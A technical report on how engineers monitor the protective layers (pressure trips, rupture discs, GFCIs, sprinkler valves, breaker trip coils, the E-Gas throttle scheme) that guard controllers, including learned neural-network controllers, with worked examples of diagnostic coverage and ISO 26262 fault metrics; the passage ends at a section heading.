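# Independent Monitoring of Protective Layers That Guard Learned Controllers

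## Protective layers, learned controllers and hidden failures

A protective layer is a simple device or a fixed set of rules that stops a machine from doing harm when its controller fails. Because the layer seldom has to act, it can stay broken for months before anyone notices. Engineers therefore add a separate monitor to check the layer and schedule tests of both. This arrangement is decades old, but the controller may now be a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and changes whenever someone retrains it.

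Take a closed steel vessel in which a chemical plant heats a liquid. A *controller* reads the temperature and pressure about once a second and sets the power of the heater, so as to finish each batch quickly. If it sets the power too high for too long, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. The British standard for such vessels, which Margetts (1987), in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*, quoted at the outset, demands protection from excessive pressure on every one of them. Here the protection is a high-pressure trip. It consists of a pressure sensor, a small logic unit with a fixed limit, and a contactor, which is a heavy electrical switch in the heater's supply. When the pressure passes the limit, the logic unit opens the contactor and the heat stops. (A real vessel would normally have a relief valve as well.)

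The trip is this vessel's *protective layer*. The vessel's *safe state*, in which it can do no harm, is with the heater off. A *demand* occurs when the pressure reaches the limit and the trip must act to prevent a burst. The British safety regulator HSE counts a layer as "low demand" if it has to act no more than once a year. HSE's guidance distinguishes the two devices in the same way. The controller keeps the process within its normal operating limits, and the trip acts when the process is at risk of leaving its safe limits.

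### Failures that show and failures that do not

Suppose the wire from the trip's sensor snaps. If the contactor is designed to stay closed only while it receives a steady signal, it opens and the heater turns off unnecessarily. The operators notice within minutes, lose a batch and repair the wire.

Now suppose sludge plugs the short pipe between the vessel and the sensor while the pressure is normal. The sensor keeps reading the pressure trapped behind the plug. The controller and heater still work, and the display shows a plausible number. The trip will not act however high the real pressure rises, and the fault may go unnoticed until the vessel bursts.

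Engineers call the snapped wire a safe failure. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines this as a failure that triggers the safety function without cause or makes this more likely, according to the text reproduced by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. The plugged pipe is a dangerous failure, which HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* classes as "undetected" if no automatic check reveals it. In aviation, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an American rule for large aircraft, describes latent failures as those "not detected or annunciated when they occur". This report uses the term *hidden failure* for all industries.

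Neither a plugged pipe nor a controller error does harm on its own, but the vessel bursts if the controller errs while the pipe is plugged. This becomes more likely the longer the pipe stays plugged. As HSE explains, the chance that a hidden failure has already happened grows with time, which raises the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the layer does not work when it is needed. That probability falls only when someone finds and repairs the fault. The FAA wrote its rule partly because weak design standards for latent failures had led to accidents and incidents. Its earlier regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such pairs and write the necessary maintenance tasks into the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

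False trips can also reduce safety, though less directly. The US Air Force's Auto GCAS is a protective layer that takes over a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) recounts that one pilot, interviewed during its development, expected a single false pull-up to make pilots switch it off. Setting the limit very cautiously may therefore cause false trips that lead users to disable the layer.

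### The two levels

The first level protects the plant from the controller. The trip measures the pressure, and its only permitted action is to cut the heat. It needs no information about why the pressure rose, which is largely why it can be so simple.

The second level checks that the first can still do its job. An *integrity monitor* watches the trip, while the trip responds to danger in the vessel. The monitor can check whether the sensor's signal is within a possible range, whether the wiring is intact and whether the logic unit is still running. None of these checks would catch the plugged pipe, because the trapped pressure gives a normal signal. Comparing the trip's sensor with the controller's pressure sensor, which has its own connection, might catch it. If the two readings drift apart, one of them is wrong. HSE lists this comparison among its measures against dangerous sensor failures.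 It also advises engineers to measure a failure as directly as they can. In a stirred reactor, that means measuring the torque on the stirrer's shaft rather than its speed, because a shaft that has lost its blades still turns. By the same reasoning, the monitor on the heated vessel should measure the current reaching the heater after a trip, not just the command to the contactor.

What the monitor may do about a fault depends on the machine. HSE describes three responses: raise an alarm, trip the plant or, where several sensors vote, disable the faulty one. On the vessel, tripping the plant is nearly always possible because a single switch puts it in a safe state, although the batch is lost. An aircraft in flight has no such switch. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement for Auto GCAS that forbids a recovery manoeuvre when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With bad navigation data, the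 system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The monitor therefore withdraws the protection, and the aircraft flies on without it.

The integrity monitor also seldom acts and can fail without a sign. A third device to monitor it could fail in the same way. Engineers therefore schedule *proof tests*, which are meant to reveal hidden failures so that technicians can repair them. On the vessel, technicians apply pressure at the far end of the sensor's pipe until it passes the limit, and check whether the heater loses power. Then they disconnect the sensor and check whether the monitor raises its alarm. The *test interval* is the time between proof tests of the same item.

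The layer needs both the monitor and the test. The monitor can find some failures within seconds but will never find others. A good test finds most of those, though perhaps months after they occur. According to HSE, the layer's integrity depends critically on the test interval when automatic checks catch few failures, but when they catch many, it depends heavily on how often the checks run and how quickly someone repairs what they find.

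### Why the burden of proof moves to the layer

The discussion so far applies to any controller. Suppose the plant replaces its old one, which followed written equations, with a neural network trained on plant records and simulated batches. The new one is a *learned controller*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than a written specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from an industrial working group on certification, explains that data determine what a learned component does, whereas instructions determine what a classical algorithm does. An engineer can check instructions against a specification line by line, but can't do the same with the numbers inside a trained network. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) argues that this lack of an explicit design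 undermines the basis on which engineers verify critical systems. Mathematical proofs about networks partly address the problem. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledged notable work on provably safe neural controllers, but judged in 2022 that the complexity and changeability of these systems often rule out rigorous guarantees.

When inspection is not enough to show that a life-critical controller is reliable, testing is impractical because it would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli assumed a typical requirement for such systems, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10<sup>10</sup> hours. With *n* copies tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 10<sup>10</sup>/*n* hours, or about 1.14 million years for one copy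 and 114 years for ten thousand. A single failure is very weak statistical evidence, so a serious test would take even longer.

Testing faster than real time helps little when a system receives frequent inputs in service. By the same paper's figures, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. The vessel's controller, which receives one input a second, would need about 114,000 years at that testing speed.

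Not every plant needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion. HSE allows no claim better than 10<sup>-5</sup> dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system, or roughly one in eleven years of running, and a company with a few dozen identical vessels could gather evidence about a rate like that. But a burst every eleven years is not tolerable, so the protective layer has to make bursts rarer. Retraining also weakens the company's evidence, because each updated controller starts with no hours of testing. Terrosi and colleagues contrast this with established practice, in which engineers change a safety-critical system as little as possible and document each change.

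This makes it attractive to base the safety argument on the protective layer, which is small and stays the same. The hope is that engineers can then retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument, a property that *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls "separation". The paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions that separation requires.

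A protective layer can also compensate for only so much bad control. Hobbs and colleagues present such layers as an addition to some level of confidence in the controller, not a substitute for it. Similarly, HSE requires that failures of ordinary control systems not place more demands on the protective layer than its designers anticipated. If a retrained controller runs the vessel so close to the limit that the trip must act every week, a trip designed for one demand a year is operating outside the conditions its designers assessed. HSE's guidance, which long predates today's neural networks, treats direct control of a process by a learning system as novel and in need of its own risk assessment.

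### Two meanings of "monitor"

Much of the research on guarding learned controllers is called *runtime assurance*, a design in which an unverified controller runs under a verified layer that can overrule it. Its terminology conflicts with that of plant engineers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a typical runtime assurance system as a "monitor" that watches the machine and the controller's output, and a simple *backup controller* that takes over when necessary. In the simulated car that Terrosi and colleagues studied, the "Safety Monitor" senses obstacles with a laser scanner and triggers emergency braking. The "safety monitor" in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) switches from a neural network to a safe controller after a push disturbs the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses "runtime monitor" for the part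 that decides whether the learned controller may keep its authority.

All of these correspond to the pressure sensor and logic unit of the trip on the heated vessel. They monitor the plant or its controller, so here they count as part of the protective layer. "Integrity monitor" means only the device or program that monitors that layer.

The difference matters when someone reports that "the monitor has failed". As Terrosi and colleagues use the term, the car has lost its emergency braking. At the second level, it means that the braking still works but nobody would notice if it stopped. Hobbs and colleagues also cover the second level, under the heading of integrity monitoring. Their examples are checking for missing "heartbeat" signals, which components send regularly to show that they are running, and checking that incoming data fall within a reasonable range. The standard vocabulary is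 being revised. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of the definitions in IEC 61508, adds terms for artificial intelligence, diagnostic functions and levels of independence.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" is similarly easy to confuse, and a mix-up can put a wrong number into a safety argument. *Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the layer's dangerous failures that the integrity monitor detects. Suppose the trips on many identical vessels suffer 100 dangerous failures over many years. The monitors detect 90 of them, mostly plugged pipes and dead logic units. They miss the other 10, in which the contactor's contacts have welded together, a fault that has no effect until the contactor has to open. Diagnostic coverage is 90%.

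*Hazard coverage* is the share of the controller's dangerous situations that a working layer averts. Terrosi and colleagues, who call it "coverage", divided the number of crashes that the safety monitor prevented by the number that the controller would have caused alone. Suppose the vessel's controller can create danger either by overheating the liquid or by letting in an ingredient so fast that the reaction makes its own heat. Cutting the heater stops the overheating but may do nothing about the runaway reaction, for which a plant may need emergency cooling or a chemical that stops the reaction. If 80 of every 100 dangerous situations are plain overheating, and the trip averts only those, its hazard coverage is 80% even when all its parts work.

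A better integrity monitor would raise diagnostic coverage above 90% but leave hazard coverage at 80%. Retraining the controller can change hazard coverage, because it can change the mix of dangerous situations that reach the trip. If the network learns to avoid overheating but still sometimes adds the ingredient too fast, the same trip will have lower hazard coverage than before. Retraining does not affect diagnostic coverage, provided that the monitor does not depend on the controller's own signals.

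## How passive safety devices are monitored

Diagnostic coverage depends on what a monitor can measure while the protective layer is idle. Passive devices offer few options because they have no processor to run self-checks, and their protective action is usually undesirable during normal operation. A plant can't burst its safety discs every week to check that they work, so the monitor has to measure something less drastic. Devices vary considerably in how closely that measurement reflects the real protective action.

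### A rupture disc under a relief valve

A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit. Corrosive or sticky contents can ruin the valve, so plants often fit a rupture disc underneath it. The disc is a thin sheet that seals the valve off from the vessel until high pressure bursts it, and the valve cannot relieve any pressure before then.

The disc responds to the difference in pressure between its two faces. If it bursts at a difference of Δ*p*, and the space between disc and valve holds a pressure *p*<sub>space</sub>, the vessel pressure at which it bursts is

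*p*<sub>burst</sub> = Δ*p* + *p*<sub>space</sub>

The space is normally at atmospheric pressure, which a gauge shows as zero, and a 10 bar disc bursts at 10 bar. A pinhole in the disc is far too small to relieve the vessel, but over days it can let pressure build up in the short space above. With 3 bar trapped there, the disc bursts only when the vessel reaches 13 bar. The trapped pressure can keep rising towards the vessel's normal running pressure, so in a vessel that runs at 6 bar, a sudden surge might have to reach about 16 bar to burst the disc.

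CCPS's *Hazards of Relief Devices in Series* (2006), a one-page bulletin for plant workers from an American process-safety body, gives an example of the same fault with a 100 psi disc and 50 psi behind it. The disc would not burst until the vessel reached about 150 psi, and a hose, gasket or sight glass elsewhere on the vessel may fail first. The magazine Chemical Engineering attributes such disc leaks to mishandling, corrosion or other damage.

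The monitor is a pressure gauge on the space. The vessel rules published by the Wisconsin Legislature require a gauge there or one of several alternatives, such as a free vent or a try cock (a small valve that a worker opens to check whether anything comes out). A plain gauge raises no alarm, so detecting a problem depends on the person who reads it. The bulletin advises understanding the reading as well as recording it, and getting the problem corrected as soon as possible. The reading alone may not show whether the disc has a pinhole or has already burst.

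A zero reading doesn't show whether the relief valve above has seized, whether the outlet pipe is blocked, or whether the disc has the right rating. A gauge with a plugged connection can also read zero.

### A socket that tests itself

A ground-fault circuit interrupter, or GFCI, compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. A difference of a few thousandths of an ampere means some current is leaking to earth, perhaps through a person, and the device opens its contacts. If its electronics fail, the socket usually keeps supplying power.

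After reports of dead units in 1999, the American manufacturers' association NEMA had home inspectors press the test buttons on 2,680 ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) in 1,090 homes. NEMA's *GFCI Field Test Survey Report* (2001) counted 211 failures among 2,527 sockets (8%) and 22 among 153 units built into circuit breakers (14%). Only 15 of the failed sockets failed safely, by tripping and refusing to reset. Another 145 did not trip. The remaining 51 tripped, but a lamp plugged into them stayed lit. An inspector who pressed the button and heard the click, but did not plug in a lamp, would have passed those 51.

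The 8% figure reflects a lack of protection at the wall more than broken devices. Of the 90 failed sockets that electricians recovered, 56% worked in the laboratory, and some of these had failed only because an installer had wired them backwards. None of the nine recovered breakers worked. The figure for breakers is less certain because the sample was small and inspectors judged them by the movement of the handle, without a lamp to confirm that the power was off.

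In CPSC (2001), staff of the US consumer-safety regulator blamed failures of ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) mainly on power surges and damp, and called for major upgrades to UL 943, the American product standard for these devices. A later analysis of the same survey, CPSC (2004), found a statistical link between a unit's age and whether it worked. On 29 June 2015, UL 943 began requiring new units to test themselves automatically. The industry's reasons, according to Electrical Contractor's *NEMA and UL Revise GFCI Standard, Phase Out Old GFCIs*, were that most users don't press the test button regularly and that a unit can fail between presses even if they do.

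A self-test has to run without cutting power to the refrigerator, so it checks the sensing and triggering parts without opening the contacts. To certify a design, a laboratory disables one component at a time and checks that the self-test detects the fault. According to a checklist for the standard from the testing company Intertek, "welded power contacts need not be considered". A handout from the manufacturer Leviton lists a break in the solenoid, the electromagnet that pulls the contacts apart, among the component faults, but breaker units are exempt from that check. A unit can therefore pass its self-test for years with contacts that will never separate. Leviton's summary of the 2015 rule notes that the self-test does not replace the manual test.

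When the self-test fails, the unit must either cut off the power and refuse to reset or give a visible or audible warning. Lee (2021), writing for the regulator's staff, says that UL, which is responsible for the standard, once accepted a breaker handle that *failed to move* as a visible warning. In July 2020 the standard's technical panel voted that the handle must visibly move. Lee's letter urged UL to enforce the visible-warning rule sooner, after enforcement had slipped from May 2021 to August 2024.

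### A sprinkler valve and its switch

In most sprinkler systems, the pipes are kept full of water, and heat opens the heads nearest a fire. A control valve on the supply lets plumbers shut off the water for repairs. If nobody reopens it, the building looks the same, and water trapped above the valve may keep the pressure gauge at its normal reading.

Shut-offs are the most common cause of sprinkler failure, or close to it. *NFPA sprinkler statistics* (Bieber) summarises figures that the American fire-safety association NFPA published in 2024 for fires between 2017 and 2021. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off. Of the systems that did not operate, 61% had been turned off. Manual intervention accounted for another 15%, damaged components for 9%, poor maintenance for 9% and an unsuitable type of system for 6%. An earlier NFPA study, *U.S. Experience with Sprinklers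 and Other Fire Extinguishing Equipment* (Rohr and Hall, 2005), found a failure rate of 7%, nearly all of it due to shut-offs and other human errors.

By these figures, someone had turned off the sprinklers in about five of every hundred fires that should have set them off (61% of 8%). Preventing every such case would raise the share of these fires in which sprinklers operate from 92% to about 97%. Most of the shutdowns were probably closed valves, but the statistics don't separate these from other kinds, and fire crews rather than sprinkler engineers filled in the forms.

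The monitor is a switch on the valve that changes state when the stem leaves the fully open position. It sends a signal to a panel, and someone has to go and find the cause. Bieber recommends this kind of electrical monitoring. The German testing body VdS has long made it standard in systems built to its rules, while other rules leave it optional at most. Even with a perfect switch on every valve, diagnostic coverage for failures to operate would be at most 61%.

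A sprinkler system can have an open valve and still deliver no water, because the tank is empty, the pump has failed or the pipe is blocked with rust. Even when water flows, it may not put out the fire. Among systems that operated but did not control the fire, the water failed to reach the flames in 48% of cases, and there was too little of it in 30%. Bieber gives the example of a hotel that fills a storeroom meant for chairs with foam mattresses. The whole sprinkler system still works, and the switch correctly indicates an open valve, but a fire in that room would now be a different kind of fire. This is a loss of hazard coverage, which a monitor on the equipment can't detect.

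### A trip coil and its standing current

On the electricity grid, a relay that detects a short circuit sends battery current through a coil in a circuit breaker. The coil drives a plunger that releases a latch, and springs pull the breaker open. According to Wade, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Advancements in Relay Contact Output Self-Testing and Trip Circuit Monitoring Capabilities*, this trip circuit may have to work within milliseconds after months or years idle. A broken wire or burnt-out coil has no effect on the power flowing through the closed breaker. If the breaker then fails to open, another one further up the line has to clear the short circuit, and more customers lose power.

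The oldest monitor is a lamp wired across the trip contacts. A small current through the lamp and the trip coil keeps the lamp lit as long as the battery, wiring and coil form an unbroken loop. Modern versions replace the lamp with an electronic relay. Siemens' *Trip circuit monitoring* describes one that uses between 0.7 and 1.5 milliamperes. Wade and colleagues give 2 to 12 amperes as the typical current for a real trip, more than a thousand times as much. The monitoring current is deliberately small because a continuous current strong enough to move the coil's plunger would open the breaker.

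The trickle therefore shows that current can flow through the coil, but not that the plunger will move or the latch will release. It also doesn't show that the relay's own contact will close, because the monitoring current bypasses that contact. Where one contact feeds three coils in parallel, a break in one coil goes undetected because the current can still flow through the other two.

Rules from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, make the same distinction. Under NERC's *Standard PRC-005-6*, trip wiring with a monitor and alarm needs no periodic maintenance. The coil that the wiring feeds must still operate the breaker at least once every six years, "regardless of any monitoring". NERC's *PRC-005-7 Supplementary Reference and FAQ* (2023) explains that monitoring here means checking for continuity or voltage, and that a trip during a real fault counts as the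 required operation.

The grid's planning standard is less strict. Jayasekara and Schroeder report in *ERO Enterprise Endorses Implementation Guidance for Standard TPL-001-5.1 (Trip Circuit Monitoring)* that planners may leave a lone trip coil out of their studies of single failures if its monitor reports to a control centre. Guidance endorsed in November 2025 extends this exemption to the wiring that monitor covers. The exemption seems reasonable for a broken wire, because the alarm will normally bring a repair crew before the next fault. It is harder to justify for a seized plunger, which raises no alarm.

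### Signs of readiness

In all four cases, the monitor measures a condition that the protective action needs, and a good reading is taken to mean that the action would succeed. The conditions are that the space above the disc is empty, the electronics respond, the valve is open, and the coil conducts. Each condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a bad reading is much stronger evidence than a good one. If the coil is open, the breaker will not trip by that coil, but if the coil is intact, the breaker could still fail to trip for other reasons.

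A better monitor leaves fewer failures undetected, but it can't easily detect them all because it would have to test the protective action itself. That would mean destroying the rupture disc, cutting the power or disconnecting a transmission line. The undetected failures are therefore often in the final moving part, and only a proof test or a real demand reveals them.

Recording each trip provides more evidence. Wade and colleagues built a relay contact that measures the current through the coil during a trip. One breaker's current followed almost the same curve in 385 trips over three years, so a change in the curve is informative. A break in one of three parallel coils cuts the peak current to two-thirds of its usual value. A sluggish breaker produces a longer pulse, in one example 30 milliseconds longer than the usual 55. But the method provides no data until the breaker trips, and the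 first trip after a long rest matters most. Wade and colleagues cite an investigation of more than 700 breakers in which those with poor lubrication were slow on the first trip and then freed themselves, so technicians who tested them afterwards found nothing wrong.

### Raising an alarm or forcing a stop

A self-testing GFCI that detects its own failure can either raise an alarm or shut off the power, and the designer of any monitor faces the same choice. An alarm keeps the service running without protection until someone makes a repair, while a shutdown removes the danger but also stops the service.

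As a rough comparison, suppose demands arrive at a rate *d* per hour, an unprotected demand does harm worth *H*, and a stop costs *s* per hour in lost service. Until the repair, running with only an alarm costs *dH* per hour on average, so stopping is better when *dH* > *s*. For example, if the heated vessel has one demand a year and a burst would cost £10 million, running it without its trip costs about £1,140 an hour in expected damage. The monitor should stop the vessel if idleness costs £200 an hour. At £5,000 an hour, an alarm is cheaper, though a regulator would be unlikely to accept that where people work beside the vessel.

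The comparison makes the alarm look better than it is, because it assumes that someone responds equally fast in both cases. Owners replace a dead socket because it annoys them, but they may ignore a small red light for years. NERC's standard therefore gives credit for a monitor only if its alarm reaches, within 24 hours of detection, a place where someone can start a repair. The standard also requires a check of the alarm path every 12 years, unless a break in that path raises its own alarm.

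If a monitor forces a stop, every false detection interrupts the service. A stop is also possible only where a safe state exists and the equipment for reaching it still works. A monitor that finds a broken trip coil can't use that coil to open the breaker, and a building with its sprinklers off has no safe state short of evacuation. In both cases an alarm is almost the only option, even if calculations favor a stop.

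### Fail-safe design

Some failures need no monitor because the device is designed to trip when they occur. In a *fail-safe* device, a steady supply of power or signal holds back the protective action, and losing that supply triggers it. The contactor on the heated vessel works this way, so a dead power supply, a loose terminal or a snapped wire shuts off the heater, where otherwise the failure would be hidden.

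Most grid breakers need power to trip, because if they opened on loss of power, one flat battery could disconnect a whole substation. A dead battery therefore disables the protection, so engineers must monitor the battery. NERC's standard requires a voltage check every four months where the voltage is not monitored automatically. The monitor itself can still be fail-safe, since a false alarm does far less harm than a false trip. ABB's *Static Trip Circuit Supervision relay TCS* describes a device whose output relay stays energised in normal operation and drops out, raising the alarm, if the trip circuit or the device itself develops a fault, or if the supply is lost.

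The free vent that the vessel rules allow in place of a gauge applies the same idea without electricity. Gas that leaks through a pinhole escapes through the vent, so no pressure builds up and the 10 bar disc still bursts at 10 bar. But if dirt plugs the vent, pressure builds up with no gauge to show it.

Fail-safe design covers only failures that interrupt the signal or power keeping the protection from acting. A plugged sensor pipe leaves the signal looking normal. If a short circuit feeds the contactor's coil from another supply, the heater stays on after the logic unit signals it to turn off. Welded contacts keep the heater on even when the coil has lost its current. The vessel's trip therefore still needs its monitor and proof tests.

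## How programmable protective layers are monitored

A protective layer that is a program, rather than a disc or a valve, can test its own calculation many times a second without interrupting anything. But a processor can also fail by computing wrong numbers while it continues to run and send signals. Carmakers faced this problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with sensors and a computer. Their solution is the E-Gas concept, named after the electronic accelerator.

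### Three levels in an electronic throttle

In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer reads the pedal's position and decides how far to open the flap that admits air to the engine, how much fuel to inject and when to ignite it. If the computer makes a mistake, the car may accelerate with the driver's foot off the pedal. *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), a blogger's annotated copy of the 17 guidelines, names Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler as the concept's originators. These companies found that their monitoring systems were already much alike, and agreed on a standard version that suppliers could also use without worrying about patents.

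Level 1 is the controller. It calculates the torque, or turning force, that the driver requests and sets the air, fuel and ignition to produce it.

Level 2 is the protective layer, which the industry calls "function monitoring". *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, a Bosch patent from the period when the design took shape, describes its calculation. Level 2 looks up a permissible torque from the pedal position and engine speed, and estimates the actual torque from the engine's air charge, ignition angle and speed. To prevent a single noisy reading from stopping the car, a fault counter goes up by one each time the actual torque exceeds the permissible torque, and otherwise goes down. When the counter reaches its maximum, the system treats the excess as a real fault, and level 2 can switch off the throttle's drive or limit the engine's power.

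This calculation is far simpler than the controller's because it only has to detect too much torque. But it relies on the pedal to show what the driver wants. Under cruise control, the driver's foot is off the pedal while the engine drives the vehicle, so level 2 replaces the permissible torque with a fixed maximum for the engine or road speed. Level 2's hazard coverage is therefore lower when cruise control is on.

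Level 3, the integrity monitor, is needed because levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor. An older design used a second computer to check the first. In another Bosch patent, *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, Bederna and Zeller dropped the second computer to save money and gave the two levels separate programs, inputs and areas of memory. That separation works while the processor is working correctly, but a faulty arithmetic unit could corrupt both calculations in the same way. Level 3 therefore includes a small separate chip with its own connection to the circuits that drive the throttle, fuel injection and ignition.

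### Why a timer is not enough

The simplest monitor for a processor is a watchdog timer. The program must send it a pulse at regular intervals, and if the pulses stop, the timer resets the processor. This catches a program that has crashed or is stuck in a loop.

Suppose a memory fault changes one entry in level 2's table, so that the permissible torque with the pedal released is 300 newton-metres instead of 20. The program still runs through all its steps and sends its pulse on time, so the timer detects nothing, even though level 2 would now allow the engine to surge. This is a hidden failure of the protective layer, like the plugged pipe on the heated vessel.

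For the same reason, *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) uses regular pulses to detect crashes but adds an exchange of questions and answers to detect processor and memory faults. The exchange tests whether the processor can still do its work.

### Questions and answers

In Bederna and Zeller's design, the exchange runs as follows:

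1. The separate chip picks a question at random and sends it to the processor as a pulse of a certain width.
2. A short program on the processor uses the question to select some of level 2's subprograms, such as the check on the pedal or a test of the memory.
3. Each selected subprogram adds one to a first counter when it starts and two to a second counter when it finishes.
4. The processor returns both totals, and the chip compares them with the correct answer to its question.
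5. If they differ, the chip resets the processor and, if necessary, cuts off the throttle's drive or limits the engine's power.

If a question selects three subprograms, the correct answer is 3 and 6. A processor that skips one of them returns 2 and 4, and a processor that jumps out of a subprogram halfway returns 3 and 4. Choosing the question at random catches a processor that keeps repeating an old answer. Bederna and Zeller found that two different questions were enough, which keeps the chip very simple. A repeated answer then has an even chance of being right each time, and about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row.

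These totals show that the subprograms ran to completion, but not that their arithmetic was right. The processor with the corrupted torque table would still return 3 and 6. *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit* checks the arithmetic by making level 2 calculate with false readings. While the driver's foot is off the pedal, the chip sends a test signal, for example every 200 milliseconds. Level 2 then replaces the real air charge and ignition angle with stored values that imply a high torque. Since the permissible torque is low, a healthy level 2 must detect a fault, run its counter up to the maximum and report this to the chip.

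The chip waits just long enough for the counter to fill. If no report arrives, level 2 may be broken, or cruise control may have raised the permissible torque. The chip therefore keeps the test signal on, and level 2 repeats the calculation as if cruise control were off. If there is still no report, the chip shuts off the fuel, ignition and air, or restricts the engine to an emergency mode. Level 1 uses the real readings throughout, so the test does not affect the engine.

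A second version in the patent checks the values that level 2 calculates. The chip selects a set of test readings, level 2 returns the difference between actual and permissible torque, and the chip compares that difference with a stored result. Some sets describe normal driving and others describe a fault, so a level 2 that always raised an alarm would also fail the test.

The patent describes this as an almost 100% check of level 2. That figure can only apply to the calculation, because the test readings bypass the sensors. The tests would not detect a pedal sensor stuck at half-throttle. Carmakers check for such faults separately by fitting two pedal sensors and comparing their readings.

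Many current watchdog chips also set a time window for the answer. A late answer suggests that the processor is overloaded or stuck, and an early one suggests that the processor's clock is running fast or that it has skipped some work. The chip usually counts wrong or mistimed answers and triggers the cut-off when the count reaches a limit. A higher limit reduces false stops but leaves a faulty processor in control for longer. With a question every 200 milliseconds and a cut-off at the third error, a faulty processor could stay in control for up to 600 milliseconds, in which time a car on a motorway travels about 18 metres.

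### Testing the cut-off at every start

The chip cannot act on a fault it detects if its connection to the throttle no longer works. The E-Gas guidelines therefore require a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, the period between starting the engine and stopping it. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's commentary on the guidelines, places this test at power-up.

In a typical test, the processor switches on the throttle's motor before the engine starts. The chip then disables the motor's supply, and the processor checks that the current has stopped. The test has to try each shut-off path separately, because if both opened at once, a working path would hide a broken one.

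This test checks the final switching element, which the monitors on passive devices usually miss. Engine power can be cut safely at the start of every trip because the car is standing still. The heated vessel's monitor could run a similar test between batches by opening the contactor and checking that no current reaches the heater, which would reveal welded contacts.

A start-up test cannot detect faults that develop later in the trip. A relay can pass the test, weld shut ten minutes later and stay that way unnoticed until the next start. In a private car, the fault usually goes unnoticed for about an hour. A delivery van or driverless taxi that stays powered all day goes much longer between tests, unless its designers schedule extra ones.

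### How ISO 26262 counts hidden faults

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, classifies random hardware faults by whether they can cause harm alone. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics According to ISO 26262* (2016) works through an example with electric power steering. A circuit called an H-bridge drives the steering motor, and a fault in its driver chip could cause unwanted steering. The paper puts the rate of such faults at 28 FIT, or 28 failures per billion hours.

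Without protection, these would be *single-point faults*, because each could cause harm directly. But the car has software that compares the motor's current with the commanded current and opens a relay if the difference is dangerous. The paper estimates that this software catches 90% of the faults. The other 10%, or 2.8 FIT, are *residual faults*, which still cause harm directly despite the safety mechanism.

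The remaining 25.2 FIT can cause harm only if the protection has already failed, for example because the relay's contacts have welded together. A welded relay is harmless until the H-bridge also fails. Under the standard, it is a *latent fault* if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects it within a set time, called the multiple-point fault detection interval. Designers often choose one driving cycle, which the paper takes to be an hour. The protection has far less time to react to a faulty H-bridge, because it must do so before the car leaves its lane.

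The standard applies the term "diagnostic coverage" both to the 90% of H-bridge faults that the protection catches and to the share of relay faults that the start-up test catches. Here, only the relay figure counts as diagnostic coverage, because only the relay belongs to the protective layer.

To limit latent faults, ISO 26262 uses a ratio called the latent-fault metric:

LFM = 1 − Σ*λ*<sub>latent</sub> / Σ(*λ* − *λ*<sub>single</sub> − *λ*<sub>residual</sub>)

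Here *λ* is the total failure rate of each safety-related hardware part, and the subscripts mark the latent, single-point and residual portions. The denominator leaves out faults that cause harm directly, because a separate single-point fault metric covers those. The target for the latent-fault metric depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D as the danger increases. The metric should be at least 60% for ASIL B, 80% for ASIL C and 90% for ASIL D.

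Suppose the steering relay welds shut at an illustrative rate of 10 FIT, and the H-bridge driver and the relay are the only parts. The total is 38 FIT, and subtracting the 2.8 FIT of residual faults leaves 35.2. Without a start-up test, all 10 FIT of relay faults are latent, and the latent-fault metric is 1 − 10/35.2, or about 72%, which is enough for ASIL B but not for C or D. If a start-up test catches 90% of the relay faults, only 1 FIT stays latent and the metric rises to about 97%.

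The relay test does not reduce the residual faults. The single-point fault metric for this example is 1 − 2.8/38, or about 93%, against a target of 99% for ASIL D. The current check would have to catch nearly 99% of the H-bridge faults, instead of 90%, to reach the target. The residual faults also account for more than a quarter of the 10 FIT that the standard allows for the whole hazard at ASIL D.

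Because the latent-fault metric is a ratio, a designer can also improve it without fixing anything. If the designer adds a memory chip with 100 FIT of faults, all of which an error-correcting code detects, and removes the relay test again, the metric becomes 1 − 10/135.2, or about 93%. This meets the ASIL D target even though nobody tests the relay. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues report the same effect in a real circuit in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*. When they enlarged a protected memory from 16 entries to 1,024, the latent-fault metric rose from 77% to 87%, although the logic that checks the memory did not change. The fault counts on their slides do not reproduce these percentages, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. A reviewer should therefore look at the latent faults of each part as well as the overall ratio.

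### Active and passive parts

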